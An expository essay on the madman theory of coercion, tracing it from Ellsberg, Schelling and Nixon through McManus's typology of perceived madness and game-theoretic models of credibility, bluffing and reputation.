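# The madman theory and claims of being beyond control as ways to coerce

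## What the madman theory is and where it came from

The madman theory, which mostly concerns threats of war, holds that people will believe threats from a leader who seems irrational that they would not believe from a calm one. Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the threatener along with the victim. If one nuclear power threatens nuclear war over a disputed city, the other can reason that no sane leader would do it, and carry on as before. The political scientist Andrew Latham (2026), in *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, describes the theory as the view that a leader who looks ready for extreme action can sway an opponent by making escalation seem more likely.

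Someone who follows a madman strategy deliberately seems irrational so that others will believe threats that would also hurt the person who carried them out. When the strategy works, it works through perceived madness, which is other people's belief, true or not, that someone has abnormal preferences or does not weigh consequences.

### Threats and why people doubt them

Coercion means getting someone to act, or not to act, by threatening harm. The target is the party that receives the threat and must concede or refuse. Deterrence aims to prevent an action, and compellence aims to bring one about. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained the difference with cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the next driver to arrive has to decide whether to crash. If that next driver threatens to ram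 the parked car unless it moves, he is trying to compel. His job is harder because the decision to crash is still his, and he has to set a deadline, while the parked driver can wait indefinitely.

A threat is credible when the target believes the threatener will carry it out if refused. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France.

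Assurance is the target's belief that the threatener will leave it alone if it concedes. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way. In an example from Schelling's own home, he sometimes relied on vague hints of his anger to keep his children in order, but this stopped working when one child pointed out to another that Daddy was mad already. The madman theory faces the same problem, because seeming mad may make someone's threats more credible but their assurances less so.

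Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds nobody and that cannot be checked. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined a buyer who would pay up to 20 and a seller who knows this. The buyer says he is firmly resolved not to go above 16, but the seller cannot check his resolve. If the buyer had made a claim about his income instead, he could have shown audited accounts.

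Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, used a small game to explain why a target might doubt a threat. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a lecture from March 1959, describes the game. The victim either complies or resists, and if the victim resists, the threatener either accepts the refusal or punishes it. Because punishing harms the threatener too, the threatener usually does better by letting the matter drop once the victim has resisted. A victim who can see this in advance will resist.

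Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down, or make the victim unsure what the rational course would be. The fourth way is to appear irrational or actually be irrational, which was how Ellsberg saw Hitler. The madman strategy belongs to this fourth category, and some of the alternatives don't require an unusual character.

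### The game of chicken

The game of chicken shows how binding oneself to a course of action can coerce an opponent, and why seeming mad might have the same effect. Bertrand Russell used the game in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) to mock the nuclear policy of his day. Two drivers race towards each other along the white line of a long straight road, and the first to turn aside is the "chicken". A Stanford University page on the game scores the outcomes from 0, for a crash, to 3, for staying on course while the other driver swerves. Driver A's score comes first in each cell.

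| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A drives straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B is sure that A will drive straight, B swerves, because swerving gives B 1 and crashing gives B 0. If B is sure that A will swerve, B drives straight and gets 3. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the advantage goes to whoever first makes the other expect them to drive straight. Shouting "I won't swerve" achieves little, because both drivers have the same reason to shout it.

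Suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. B can see that A can no longer swerve, and must choose between 1 and 0. This is called tying hands, which means making it damaging or impossible to back down later. The economist John Kay calls a driver who could do this a certain winner, but that slightly overstates the advantage. B has to notice the wheel while there is still time to turn, and if both drivers throw out their wheels, they crash. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on the first of these problems. The Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but delays announcing it for a few days, and the attack comes before the announcement.

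A could also keep the steering wheel and act as if he would not mind a crash. If B believed him, B would still swerve.

### From Machiavelli to Haldeman

Histories of the madman theory usually start with a line from Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy*, which the political scientist Roseanne McManus quotes in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*: "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness." Machiavelli's example fits the theory poorly, though. Junius Brutus played the fool so that the king of Rome would not think him dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of trying to frightening someone. The historian Jeffrey Kimball, in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, goes back much further, to a Hittite king of the second millennium BCE who told a hostage-taker that he would destroy him and his land. This was a threat of excessive force, but a sane king with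 a large army could also have made it and meant it.

More systematic work began in the late 1950s, when nuclear weapons had made it much harder to make threats believable. In March 1959 Ellsberg gave a series of public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". One of them, "The Political Uses of Madness", is the first full statement of the theory. It dealt with Hitler's use of perceived irrationality, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *“Madman Theory” in War*. According to McManus, Ellsberg imagined a "blackmailer" who demands something of another state and threatens war if it refuses. When war would be very damaging, the blackmailer is more likely to get his way if he is "convincingly mad".

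Ellsberg thought a blackmailer could seem mad in two ways. He might seem unpredictable, so that the opponent considers him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he might seem perfectly consistent and predictable, but with payoffs the opponent would not have expected, such as complete indifference to the costs of war or a refusal to accept anything less than total victory. In either case the opponent comes to believe the threat, and gives in if war would be worse.

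Schelling cited these lectures in *The Strategy of Conflict* a year later and broadened the point. He argued that irrationality takes several forms rather than lying on a single scale with sanity at one end. A person can have inconsistent values, calculate badly, or be unable to take in a message, and a government can behave erratically simply because many people with different aims share its decisions. Some of these defects are useful in a conflict. Schelling observed that a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

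Someone who cannot hear or understand a threat is also hard to coerce. Schelling's favourite example was Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s, who wore pajamas, reportedly wept, and left Western diplomats unsure whether he had understood their warnings. Perceived madness can therefore help a leader both to make threats and to resist them, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

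The 1966 book added a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who carries nitroglycerin and walks safely past the London police because they believe he would set it off. He explains that the explosive would not protect him without that belief. Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, had already used a different name for the idea, the "rationality of irrationality", in *On Escalation* (1965), which the Hudson Institute has excerpted. He meant tactics in which a person gains a rational advantage by acting irrationally or by being expected to.

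Ellsberg was not advising anyone to behave like a madman. He wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought the approach remotely advisable, and he told McManus that he had intended it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. In *Berlin Revisited*, a 1959 letter to Harvard's student newspaper, he had already protested that all six of his lectures were abstract analysis and that he had drawn no policy for the Berlin crisis from the example of Munich.

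Schelling was a little more ambivalent. He granted that displays of impulsiveness can work, but he doubted that a government which has to look responsible could keep appearing rash forever. He also thought that becoming fanatical would be a serious drawback, even if it made threats convincing. Americans, he wrote, would have to "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity". In his History News Network article, Kimball finds no advocate of the madman strategy among the strategists around Harvard and RAND (a research organisation that worked for the US military) in those years. Henry Kissinger belonged to that circle, and in Kimball's account he came to support the strategy only later, when he worked for Nixon.

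The phrase comes from Nixon, as recalled by H. R. Haldeman, his White House chief of staff, in the 1978 memoir *The Ends of Power*. According to Haldeman, Nixon said he called it "the Madman Theory" and wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he had reached the point where he might do anything to end the war. His people would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that "we can't restrain him when he is angry", and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. Nixon's attempts to frighten Hanoi and Moscow in 1969 did not produce this result.

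The wording is Haldeman's recollection, so it is weak evidence of Nixon's exact words. There is also no good reason to think that Nixon got the idea from the theorists. Ellsberg did not believe he had influenced Nixon. Nixon had probably learned more from practising politicians than from any lecture. He had spent eight years as vice president under Dwight Eisenhower, whose administration relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, and he admired the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose reputation for rashness, he said, "scared the hell out of people".

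### Three different claims

Nixon's message, as Haldeman told it, runs together three claims that work in different ways. The chicken table helps to pull them apart.

"I do not care about the cost" is a claim about preferences. Nixon's supposed obsession with communism and the chemist's readiness to die are also matters of preference. Suppose driver A values a crash at 1.5 instead of 0. He now does better by driving straight whatever B does, getting 3 rather than 2 if B swerves and 1.5 rather than 1 if B drives straight. His choice is alarming but consistent with his preferences. McManus calls such preferences extreme and points out that game theorists would not count them as irrational, since someone may mind war very little, value the thing in dispute very highly, or simply like risk.

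"I might do anything" is a claim about how the speaker decides. A's preferences may be ordinary, with the crash at 0, but his choices no longer follow from them, so B cannot infer from the table that A will swerve to save himself. B must therefore allow for some chance of a crash, and whether that chance is enough to make B yield depends on how large it is and how terrible the crash would be. The claim has the awkward side effect of implying that A might do anything even after B has given way.

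A claim of uncontrollability is a statement that the speaker cannot stop the threatened action or cannot change the policy that produces it. It need not involve madness. In the game of chicken, it removes player A's option to swerve but leaves A's preferences and reasoning unchanged. A negotiator makes such a claim when he says with regret that his instructions allow no concession. Nixon's aides would have made one by saying that they could not restrain him.

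In practice, people mix claims of madness with claims of being beyond control. When Khrushchev met the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959, he told him angrily that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues repeated the word in chorus. His anger suggested that he might do anything, and the word "automatically" suggested that nobody would be deciding whether to launch. A listener who doubted one of these claims could still believe the other.

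### Losing control and saying that one has

Claims of uncontrollability also differ in whether the speaker is bound. A bound speaker will carry out the threat if the target refuses, while an unbound speaker says the same but would back down. The driver who has thrown away the wheel is bound, and a driver who hides it under his seat and waves his empty hands is not, though the two may look alike from the other car.

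Schelling's own advice concerned the bound kind. He wanted the United States to get into positions where it could not help reacting as it had promised. He wrote that "just saying so won't do it", because the Soviets would expect Washington to think again and find some way to give them one more chance. An army that burns the bridge behind it does more than say it will fight, because it can no longer retreat. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to the small island of Quemoy, from which they could hardly have withdrawn under fire. If the Communists attacked, those troops would have to fight, and Schelling thought the United States would probably have to help them.

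Control can also be lost gradually. Michael Kinsley, a former student of Schelling's quoted by History News Network, remembered a classroom example in which two people stand at the edge of a cliff, chained together at the ankle, and whoever holds out longer wins a prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can start dancing closer and closer to the edge, where either might slip. This is brinkmanship, which means raising a real, shared risk of disaster until one side gives way. The dancer doesn't need to persuade anyone that he is mad or wants to die, because both people can see the danger they share.

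A statement by the head of an organisation can create a real commitment, because subordinates may treat it as policy. On 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. This appeared to be only a statement, and it fit poorly with his administration's policy of proportionate response. Yet Schelling found it inconceivable that Kennedy had told his senior officials to disregard it. They would have taken it as policy, so the announcement alone must have made full-scale war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

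## When a target should give in to a seemingly mad opponent

A small increase in the chance of disaster can be reason enough to give in if the disaster would be far worse than meeting the demand. Suppose a man threatens to burn down a shopkeeper's $1 million shop unless she pays him $10,000. Arson would gain him nothing and might land him in prison, so she would normally ignore him. But he seems unhinged, so she has to consider paying.

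The target loses c if she concedes and D if she is punished. She expects punishment with probability p if she refuses and q if she concedes. High credibility means a high p, and good assurance means a low q.

If she refuses, she loses D with probability p, so her expected loss is pD. If she pays, she loses c for certain and may lose D as well, so her expected loss is c + qD. Paying is better when c + qD is less than pD. Subtracting qD from both sides gives the rule:

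(p − q)D > c

The target should concede when conceding reduces the expected damage by more than the concession costs. This assumes that the target cares only about its average loss, and that punishment does the same damage whether or not the target has conceded. A shopkeeper whom the fire would ruin might sensibly pay even at a lower risk of fire. One who hates giving in to bullies can include that in c, the cost of conceding.

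### Critical risk

Here c is $10,000 and D is $1 million. Suppose the shopkeeper is sure that the man will leave her alone if she pays, so q is 0. The rule becomes p > c/D, and c/D is 1%. At a risk of exactly 1%, refusing costs her $10,000 on average, the same as paying. The man therefore doesn't have to convince her that he will probably carry out his threat. She can be 97% sure that he is bluffing and still do better to pay, because a 3% chance of losing $1 million costs her $30,000 on average, which is more than the $10,000 he demands.

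Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. *“Coercive Diplomacy” in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) explains that the coercer has to make the target's perceived risk greater than its critical risk, and can do so by changing either one. A madman strategy raises the perceived risk. The coercer could also ask for less, which lowers c and therefore the critical risk. All these quantities are subjective estimates, which is why Ellsberg ended his earlier blackmail lecture by treating successful blackmail as an art that logic alone could not teach.

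A threat needs little credibility when the target loses little by conceding, as some bank robberies show. In InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), the economist Tim Harford describes a "little old lady" who walked into a bank in December 1958 with a glass of clear liquid and a note saying that it was acid. Throwing it would only have lengthened her prison sentence, but the teller handed over a bag of money. When police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass contained tap water. Another robber of the time got money by pretending that a comb in his waistband was a gun. The money did not belong to the tellers, so they lost almost nothing by conceding (c was close to zero), and a slight doubt about the robber's sanity was enough to make them hand it over. Banks responded partly by installing locks and alarms that tellers could not override.

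The same comparison helps to explain why a threat that worked against Moscow failed against Hanoi. Ellsberg helped make American policy on both the Cuban missile crisis and the escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. Soviet leaders could remove their missiles from Cuba without endangering their own government. Kennedy also privately told them that American missiles would soon leave Turkey, which made conceding even easier. A week of strong support from Congress, the public and America's allies then made Kennedy's final ultimatum much more credible.

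North Vietnam's leaders, by contrast, saw the war in the South as a vital struggle, so they would have had to be much surer of terrible punishment before giving it up. They also had good reason to doubt it would come. Lyndon Johnson was running for president in 1964 against a candidate who favoured bombing, and he was winning votes by implying that he would not start a large war in Asia. Ellsberg adds that Washington never told Hanoi exactly what to do. Even a frightened government would have struggled to know which concession would stop the bombing.

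Ellsberg also concluded that theories like the one he had helped to develop usually treat a conflict as a contest between a president and one opponent, and leave out the officials, voters and allies on each side. The shopkeeper can estimate p by looking at the man in front of her, but a government that faces a seemingly mad leader must also judge whether his generals would obey him and how long his public would put up with a war.

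### When conceding does not bring safety

So far the shopkeeper has been sure that paying would end the matter. Suppose instead that she is unsure what the man will do after she pays, and that she thinks there is a 5% chance he will burn the shop if she refuses. Refusing costs her 50 on average whatever q is, but the cost of paying rises with q.

| Chance of fire after paying (q) | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Better choice |
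|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10 | Pay |
| 2% | 50 | 30 | Pay |
| 4% | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 5% | 50 | 60 | Refuse |

Each percentage point added to q raises the p that the man needs by one point. When q equals p, giving in makes the target no safer, so the man loses his leverage. Threatening something worse would not restore it, because D multiplies the difference between p and q, which is zero.

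Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer can fail to give the shopkeeper a reason to pay. If he is 1% likely to burn down her shop whether or not she pays, refusing costs her 10 on average and paying costs her 20, so she should keep her money.

Ellsberg himself analysed how the fear of unprovoked punishment can defeat a threat, though he was writing about surprise nuclear attack and not about madmen. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a Soviet government that could either wait or strike first. American deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate if it strikes. But the Soviets might suspect that the Americans would attack even if they waited, and Ellsberg used the letter q for the probability they put on this. He worked out how large q would have to be before striking first looked better than waiting:

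critical risk = (v₁₁ − v₂₁) / (v₁₁ − v₁₂)

Here v₁₁ is the value to the Soviets of no war, v₂₁ the value of striking first and v₁₂ the value of being the victim of an American first strike. The numerator is what they would lose by abandoning peace and the denominator is the damage they fear if they wait, so the fraction has the same form as c/D. Suppose, for illustration, that no war is worth 0 to them, striking first −100 and suffering a first strike −1,000. They would attack if they thought an American strike more than 10% likely, even though they greatly prefer peace. If American retaliation would lower the value of striking first to −900, the critical risk rises to 90%.

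Ellsberg therefore favoured weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, because they made a Soviet strike less attractive without making an American strike much more attractive. He was wary of placing vulnerable missiles in Europe. A surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would add little to retaliation, but they would make an American first strike more damaging and give Moscow more reason to expect one. According to *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*, the Harvard Crimson's report on the lecture behind this paper, he concluded that Russia might attack if Khrushchev came to believe that America might strike first.

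In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), the game theorist Sandeep Baliga compares leaders who want to seem mad to an employer who pays staff at random. Under this "madman theory of pay", nobody has a reason to work harder. A madman who wants obedience has to do something crazy when people defy him and be accommodating when they obey, but then, Baliga says, "he's no longer mad". An employee can go to court if a boss breaks a contract, but governments have no comparable way to enforce a promise, so Baliga thinks a reputation for keeping one's word matters even more between states. His example is North Korea, whose leaders had noticed that Muammar Qaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear programme and was later killed.

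Baliga is right about leaders who act at random, but his conclusion is too strong for some other leaders people call mad. A person can want something to an abnormal degree and still be entirely reliable once he has it.

### Which kinds of madness help

Suppose the man in the shop believes the owner's father cheated his family out of exactly $10,000, and he would rather go to prison than let the matter drop. His payoffs are abnormal, as in Ellsberg's second form of madness. The shopkeeper should expect a fire if she refuses but not if she pays, so p is high and q is close to zero. Now suppose he has no grievance but sometimes sets fire to buildings when in a strange mood. His unpredictability raises p, but it raises q by about as much, so paying him achieves little.

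Unpredictability can still give leverage if it raises p more than it raises q. Anger may do this, because people tend to get angry when they don't get their way. *Credible Threats* (2025) uses anger and frustration to explain why someone would carry out a threat against his own interest, citing the psychological idea that frustration builds up when something blocks a person's goals. If the man loses his temper only when people refuse him, the shopkeeper can avoid the danger by paying.

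Abnormal payoffs can also change q. A man who enjoys fires has consistent preferences, but he might burn down the shop even after the owner pays him. The target therefore needs to know how widely the madness extends as well as what form it takes.

McManus built her 2019 typology around these two questions. The first is whether opponents think a leader weighs consequences but has extreme preferences, or sometimes fails to weigh consequences at all. The second is whether they expect this only over a particular issue or in particular circumstances, which she calls situational madness, or in general, which she calls dispositional madness. She sorts leaders by how their opponents expect them to behave rather than by medical diagnosis, because opponents will treat an impulsive leader much the same way whatever disorder they blame. The table gives her predictions and the case she chose for each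 type.

| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush's administration | Harmful: Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan's administration |

McManus expects extreme preferences on a single issue to work best because they can make a threat almost certain without weakening the assurance that conceding will bring peace. If a leader would bear any cost for one province, refusing him means war, but giving him the province may well bring peace, and his opponent need not worry much about setting a precedent. A leader who might lose his temper offers the same safety to those who concede, but leaves them less sure what will happen if they refuse. A target with a low critical risk may yield to either leader, while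 a more determined one may yield only to the first.

General extreme preferences also make threats believable, but they make concessions look futile. If the shopkeeper expects the man to keep coming back for another $10,000, her cost of conceding is much more than 10. Ten payments would bring it to 100 and raise her critical risk to 10%, assuming that one firm refusal would settle the matter. For states, a concession may also weaken the target in the next dispute, a problem that Andrew Kydd and McManus modelled in earlier work. A target that thinks it will have to fight eventually may prefer to fight before its opponent grows stronger.

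A leader who generally fails to weigh consequences is no easier to appease. He might attack because of a mood or a delusion, so the danger depends only loosely on what his opponents do.

### McManus's four cases

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had called him "half mad", but told his cabinet after meeting him that he had seen "no signs of insanity". British officials instead found Hitler's values abnormal. Chamberlain was certain that refusing him the Sudetenland would mean war. Hitler also assured Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want to rule over people who were not German. Chamberlain told his inner circle that he believed this, and Britain and France gave way.

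Hitler occupied Prague less than six months later. His assurance had worked because a target can act only on its own estimate of q, even if it is wrong. McManus suspects that Chamberlain exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win over his colleagues, but Chamberlain evidently thought they would need to hear that Hitler's aims were limited before they would concede.

Britain and the United States responded differently when Khrushchev threatened, in November 1958, to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' military access to West Berlin within six months. Western officials mostly thought that he considered war too costly to choose deliberately. They did not expect an unprovoked attack, but they feared he would react angrily if they defied him. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had contrasted him with the "chess-playing" Soviet leaders before him and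 thought him capable of acting without calculating the consequences. The British government wanted to recognise East Germany and negotiate a new agreement on access to Berlin. Eisenhower refused to back down because he believed that doing so would gravely damage America's position. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

McManus attributes the difference mainly to resolve, arguing that the Americans would tolerate a higher risk of war because they had more to lose by conceding. But the Americans also saw a lower risk of war than the British did. A State Department report of March 1959 argued that Khrushchev's mood swings were deliberate, and Nixon came to the same view after visiting Moscow that July. The case fits McManus's theory, but it doesn't show how much of the Americans' firmness came from resolve and how much from doubting that Khrushchev's volatility was real.

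The United States had to decide whether to tolerate Saddam Hussein, a seemingly mad leader. British defence intelligence described him in 2002 as a "judicious political calculator", though one with a taste for risk and a "distorted cost-benefit perspective". Bush administration officials believed he would always want more power, wrongly thought he was building weapons of mass destruction, and expected to have to fight him sooner or later. The United States invaded even though he had let weapons inspectors back into Iraq in late 2002.

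Bill Clinton's administration had faced the same man and concluded that pressure could contain him. McManus takes the contrast as a sign that perceptions of a leader matter independently of what he does. The contrast is suggestive, but McManus acknowledges that the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the two decisions and that Bush's advisers were more inclined to intervene abroad in any case.

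Reagan's officials thought even less of Qaddafi's judgement. Reagan called him "flaky" and the "mad dog of the Middle East", and the CIA judged that he was "not controllable". In 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin disco, American aircraft attacked targets in Libya, including the barracks where Qaddafi lived. McManus thinks the administration probably hoped to kill him, since it saw little prospect of influencing him. Yet Reagan said publicly that the raid would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons to alter his criminal behavior", which makes sense only if Qaddafi could respond to incentives. McManus doubts that changing his conduct was a serious aim, because senior officials' memoirs show no real discussion of how he would react.

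McManus presents the cases as a plausibility check on her theory and says they do not show that each kind of perceived madness automatically leads to a particular result. She had few well-documented crises to choose from, and all four leaders were dictators. The two whose madness she codes as situational also commanded formidable armed forces, while the two she codes as dispositional were far weaker than the United States. This is a serious problem for the comparison because a weak opponent can threaten only a small D, which alone may explain why Washington did not give in.

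McManus replies that the Bush administration attacked Saddam partly to stop him from becoming stronger, so a somewhat more powerful Iraq might still have faced an invasion. This answer is reasonable for Iraq but less convincing for Libya. She also considers whether the leaders' tactics could explain the pattern. Hitler and Khrushchev made demands backed by threats of force, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi acted first and then tried to deter a response. McManus doubts that tactics explain Saddam's and Qaddafi's failure, because their approach left the United States to start the fighting, which should in principle have helped them. Four cases cannot separate the effects of poor assurance from those of military weakness, and statistical studies of many more leaders offer a better test.

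## Why bare claims are discounted and when imitation still pays

The four leaders McManus studied had years to make an impression on foreign governments. A stranger who walks into a shop and says he cannot stop himself has only that claim to persuade the shopkeeper. She knows that a few people who say this mean it, but that a sane man who wanted her money could say the same. The more sane men who would make the claim, the less she should believe him.

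### What a claim is worth

Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 men who might threaten a shopkeeper are bound and will burn the shop if she refuses. The other 980 are unbound and would go home. All the bound men say they can't stop themselves, and each unbound man says so with probability m. If m is 10%, 98 unbound men make the claim along with the 20 bound ones. If she hears the claim, she should put the chance that it is true at 20 in 118, or about 17%.

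The same calculation works for other numbers. Let μ be the share of speakers who are bound. True claims come from a share μ of all speakers and false ones from a share (1 − μ)m. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her belief that a man who makes the claim is bound should be:

belief = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)m)

With μ at 2%, the formula gives these results.

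| Unbound speakers who make the claim (m) | Claims per 1,000 speakers | Belief that a claimant is bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 118 | 17% |
| 18.4% | 200 | 10% |
| 50% | 510 | 3.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 2% |

If an unbound man loses nothing by bluffing, every unbound man may as well try it. Then m is 100% and the formula reduces to μ, so the shopkeeper believes what she believed before the man spoke. His words don't distinguish him from anyone else, though she has no reason to distrust him in particular.

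A claim that everyone copies can still get money out of her if her belief μ is already high enough. When the man asked for $10,000 and threatened a $1 million shop, her critical risk was 1%. A belief of 2% is above that, so she should pay every man who asks, including the 980 who don't mean it, because she can't tell them from the 20 who do. The claim doesn't raise her belief, but a man should still make it, because she would take silence as a sign that he was unbound.

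This fails if the men ask for too much. If they ask for $100,000, her critical risk rises to 10%, and a 2% risk is no longer enough to make her pay. She refuses all of them, and the 20 bound men burn her shop.

### When a failed bluff costs something

A bluffer usually loses something when his bluff fails. If the shopkeeper refuses and an unbound man leaves, he has committed a crime for nothing, and she may call the police. Let G be his gain from a successful bluff and k his loss from a failed one, both in units of $10,000. G is 10 when he demands $100,000, and suppose that k is 5.

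Under these conditions, neither universal honesty nor universal bluffing can last. If no unbound man bluffed, the shopkeeper would believe every claim and pay, so unbound men would gain by bluffing. If they all bluffed, she would refuse everyone, and they would suffer the penalty for nothing. In the stable outcome, which game theorists call an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Unbound men bluff just often enough that paying and refusing are equally good for the shopkeeper, and she pays just often enough that bluffing and not bluffing are equally good for them.

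She is undecided when her belief equals her critical risk of 10%. Solving 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98m) = 0.10 gives m = 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%.

If she pays with probability r, a bluff gains the man rG on average and costs him (1 − r)k. The two are equal when

r = k / (G + k)

which is 5/15. She therefore gives in to one claim in three.

Out of 1,000 men, then, 200 make the claim, and 180 of them are bluffing. Sixty of the bluffers collect 10 each and 120 lose 5 each, so as a group they gain nothing. The bound men do worse than they would without imitators, because the shopkeeper would then always pay them. With imitators around, she refuses two-thirds of the 20 bound men, and about 13 set fires.

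If the penalty k rises from 5 to 15, the share of unbound men who bluff stays at 18%, because it depends on the shopkeeper's critical risk and not on the men's fear of the police. But she pays 60% of the time instead of 33%, so more money changes hands and about 8 shops burn instead of 13. Adding genuine madmen, however, encourages imitation. If 5% of speakers were bound, 47% of the unbound ones would bluff, and once the bound share passed 10%, they all would, because she would then pay every time.

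The example assumes that the two sides meet once, that both know all the numbers, that every bound man makes the claim and carries out the threat if he isn't paid, that no unbound man ever carries it out, and that paying brings complete safety. Relaxing the last assumption matters most for a madman strategy. If half the bound men would burn the shop even after she paid, she would need to believe there was a 20% chance that the man was bound before paying made sense, and the share of unbound men who could get away with bluffing would fall from 18% to about 8%. The example also has people choose at random, but a population in which 18% of unbound men habitually bluff and the rest never do would look the same to her.

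Real people may not settle into this balance, especially if the situation is new to them. A target who greatly overestimates the number of true madmen will give in to bluffers, and someone who bluffs before others catch on to the trick can gain a lot.

### Carrying out a threat to impress the next target

An unbound speaker may have a reason to carry out a threat if other targets are watching. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published economic models of this. In the usual example, a chain has shops in 20 towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. A price war would cost the chain more than sharing the market, so it has no reason to fight in the last town. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth town can't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. By this logic,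 rivals should enter everywhere and the chain should never fight.

This argument fails if rivals think there is a slight chance that the chain is the kind of firm that always fights. An ordinary chain can then gain by fighting the first few entrants, because giving way even once would prove that it is ordinary. The rivals foresee this and stay out of the early towns. The pretence stops being worth the cost only near the end, when few towns are left to protect.

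Ellsberg's victim could work out that the blackmailer would do better not to carry out his threat, but the victim can't be so sure when the blackmailer has nineteen more people to threaten. In that case, the imitator backs his words with actions against his immediate interest, at least for a while, so his reputation rests on more than words.

### Two sides that might both be obstinate

The chain faced rivals who had no reputation of their own to defend. In most serious disputes, both sides can refuse to concede and pretend that they never will. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed this case with a model in which two players have to divide something of value. Each player is either an ordinary bargainer or, with small probability, an obstinate type, who always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less.

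Suppose A and B each demand 60% of what they are dividing. They can agree only if one of them concedes and takes the remaining 40%. Both value an agreement 10% less for each year they wait. An ordinary player can concede at any moment, while an obstinate one never will.

Consider B's reasons for waiting. She could take 40% now, and waiting costs her 10% of that per year, or 4 points. If A gives way while she waits, she gets 60% and is 20 points better off. Waiting is therefore exactly worth its cost if A gives way at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a year. If A were giving way any faster, B would hold on, and if he were giving way more slowly, she would quit at once. When A demands a share a, B demands b, and B's discount rate is r_B, A's concession rate has to be

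λ_A = r_B (1 − a) / (a + b − 1)

The same formula gives B's rate, with the letters swapped. Each player's rate of giving way depends on the other's impatience, because that rate has to keep the other willing to wait.

The belief formula from the shop applies here. Holding out takes the place of the spoken claim, and m is the share of ordinary players who have not yet given way. m falls over time, so anyone still holding out looks increasingly likely to be obstinate. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A is obstinate, and A thinks there is a 1% chance that B is. If both gave way at 20% a year from the start, their reputations for obstinacy would grow like this.

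| Years without agreement | Chance that A is obstinate | Chance that B is obstinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 74% | 7.4% |
| 11.5 | 100% | 10% |

After about 11.5 years, every ordinary A would have given way, so B would know that an A who was still holding out would never move. A would still think B was 90% likely to be ordinary. An ordinary B would then concede immediately. This can't be an equilibrium, because A would see the concession coming and refuse to give way in the weeks before it. B would have no hope of winning in those weeks, so she would rather concede before they began.

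The only way to avoid this is for both players to reach certainty at the same moment, and B is too far behind to do that by waiting. She has to make up the difference at the very start. Out of 1,000 possible Bs, 10 are obstinate. For those 10 to make up 10% of the Bs who hold out, only 100 can hold out, so the other 900 must concede at once. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a short set of notes on the model, gives the general formula for this chance of immediate surrender. If z_A and z_B are the initial chances that each player is obstinate, and B is the one who is behind, it is

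1 − z_B × z_A^(−λ_B/λ_A)

With equal concession rates, this becomes 1 − 1%/10%, or 90%. On average, an ordinary A gets 58% of the value and an ordinary B gets 40%.

This is the strongest argument in the theoretical literature for looking slightly mad. B knows that A has only a 10% chance of being obstinate, yet she usually gives in immediately because her own reputation for obstinacy is slightly weaker. If hers also started at 10%, A would have no advantage, and neither player would concede at the outset.

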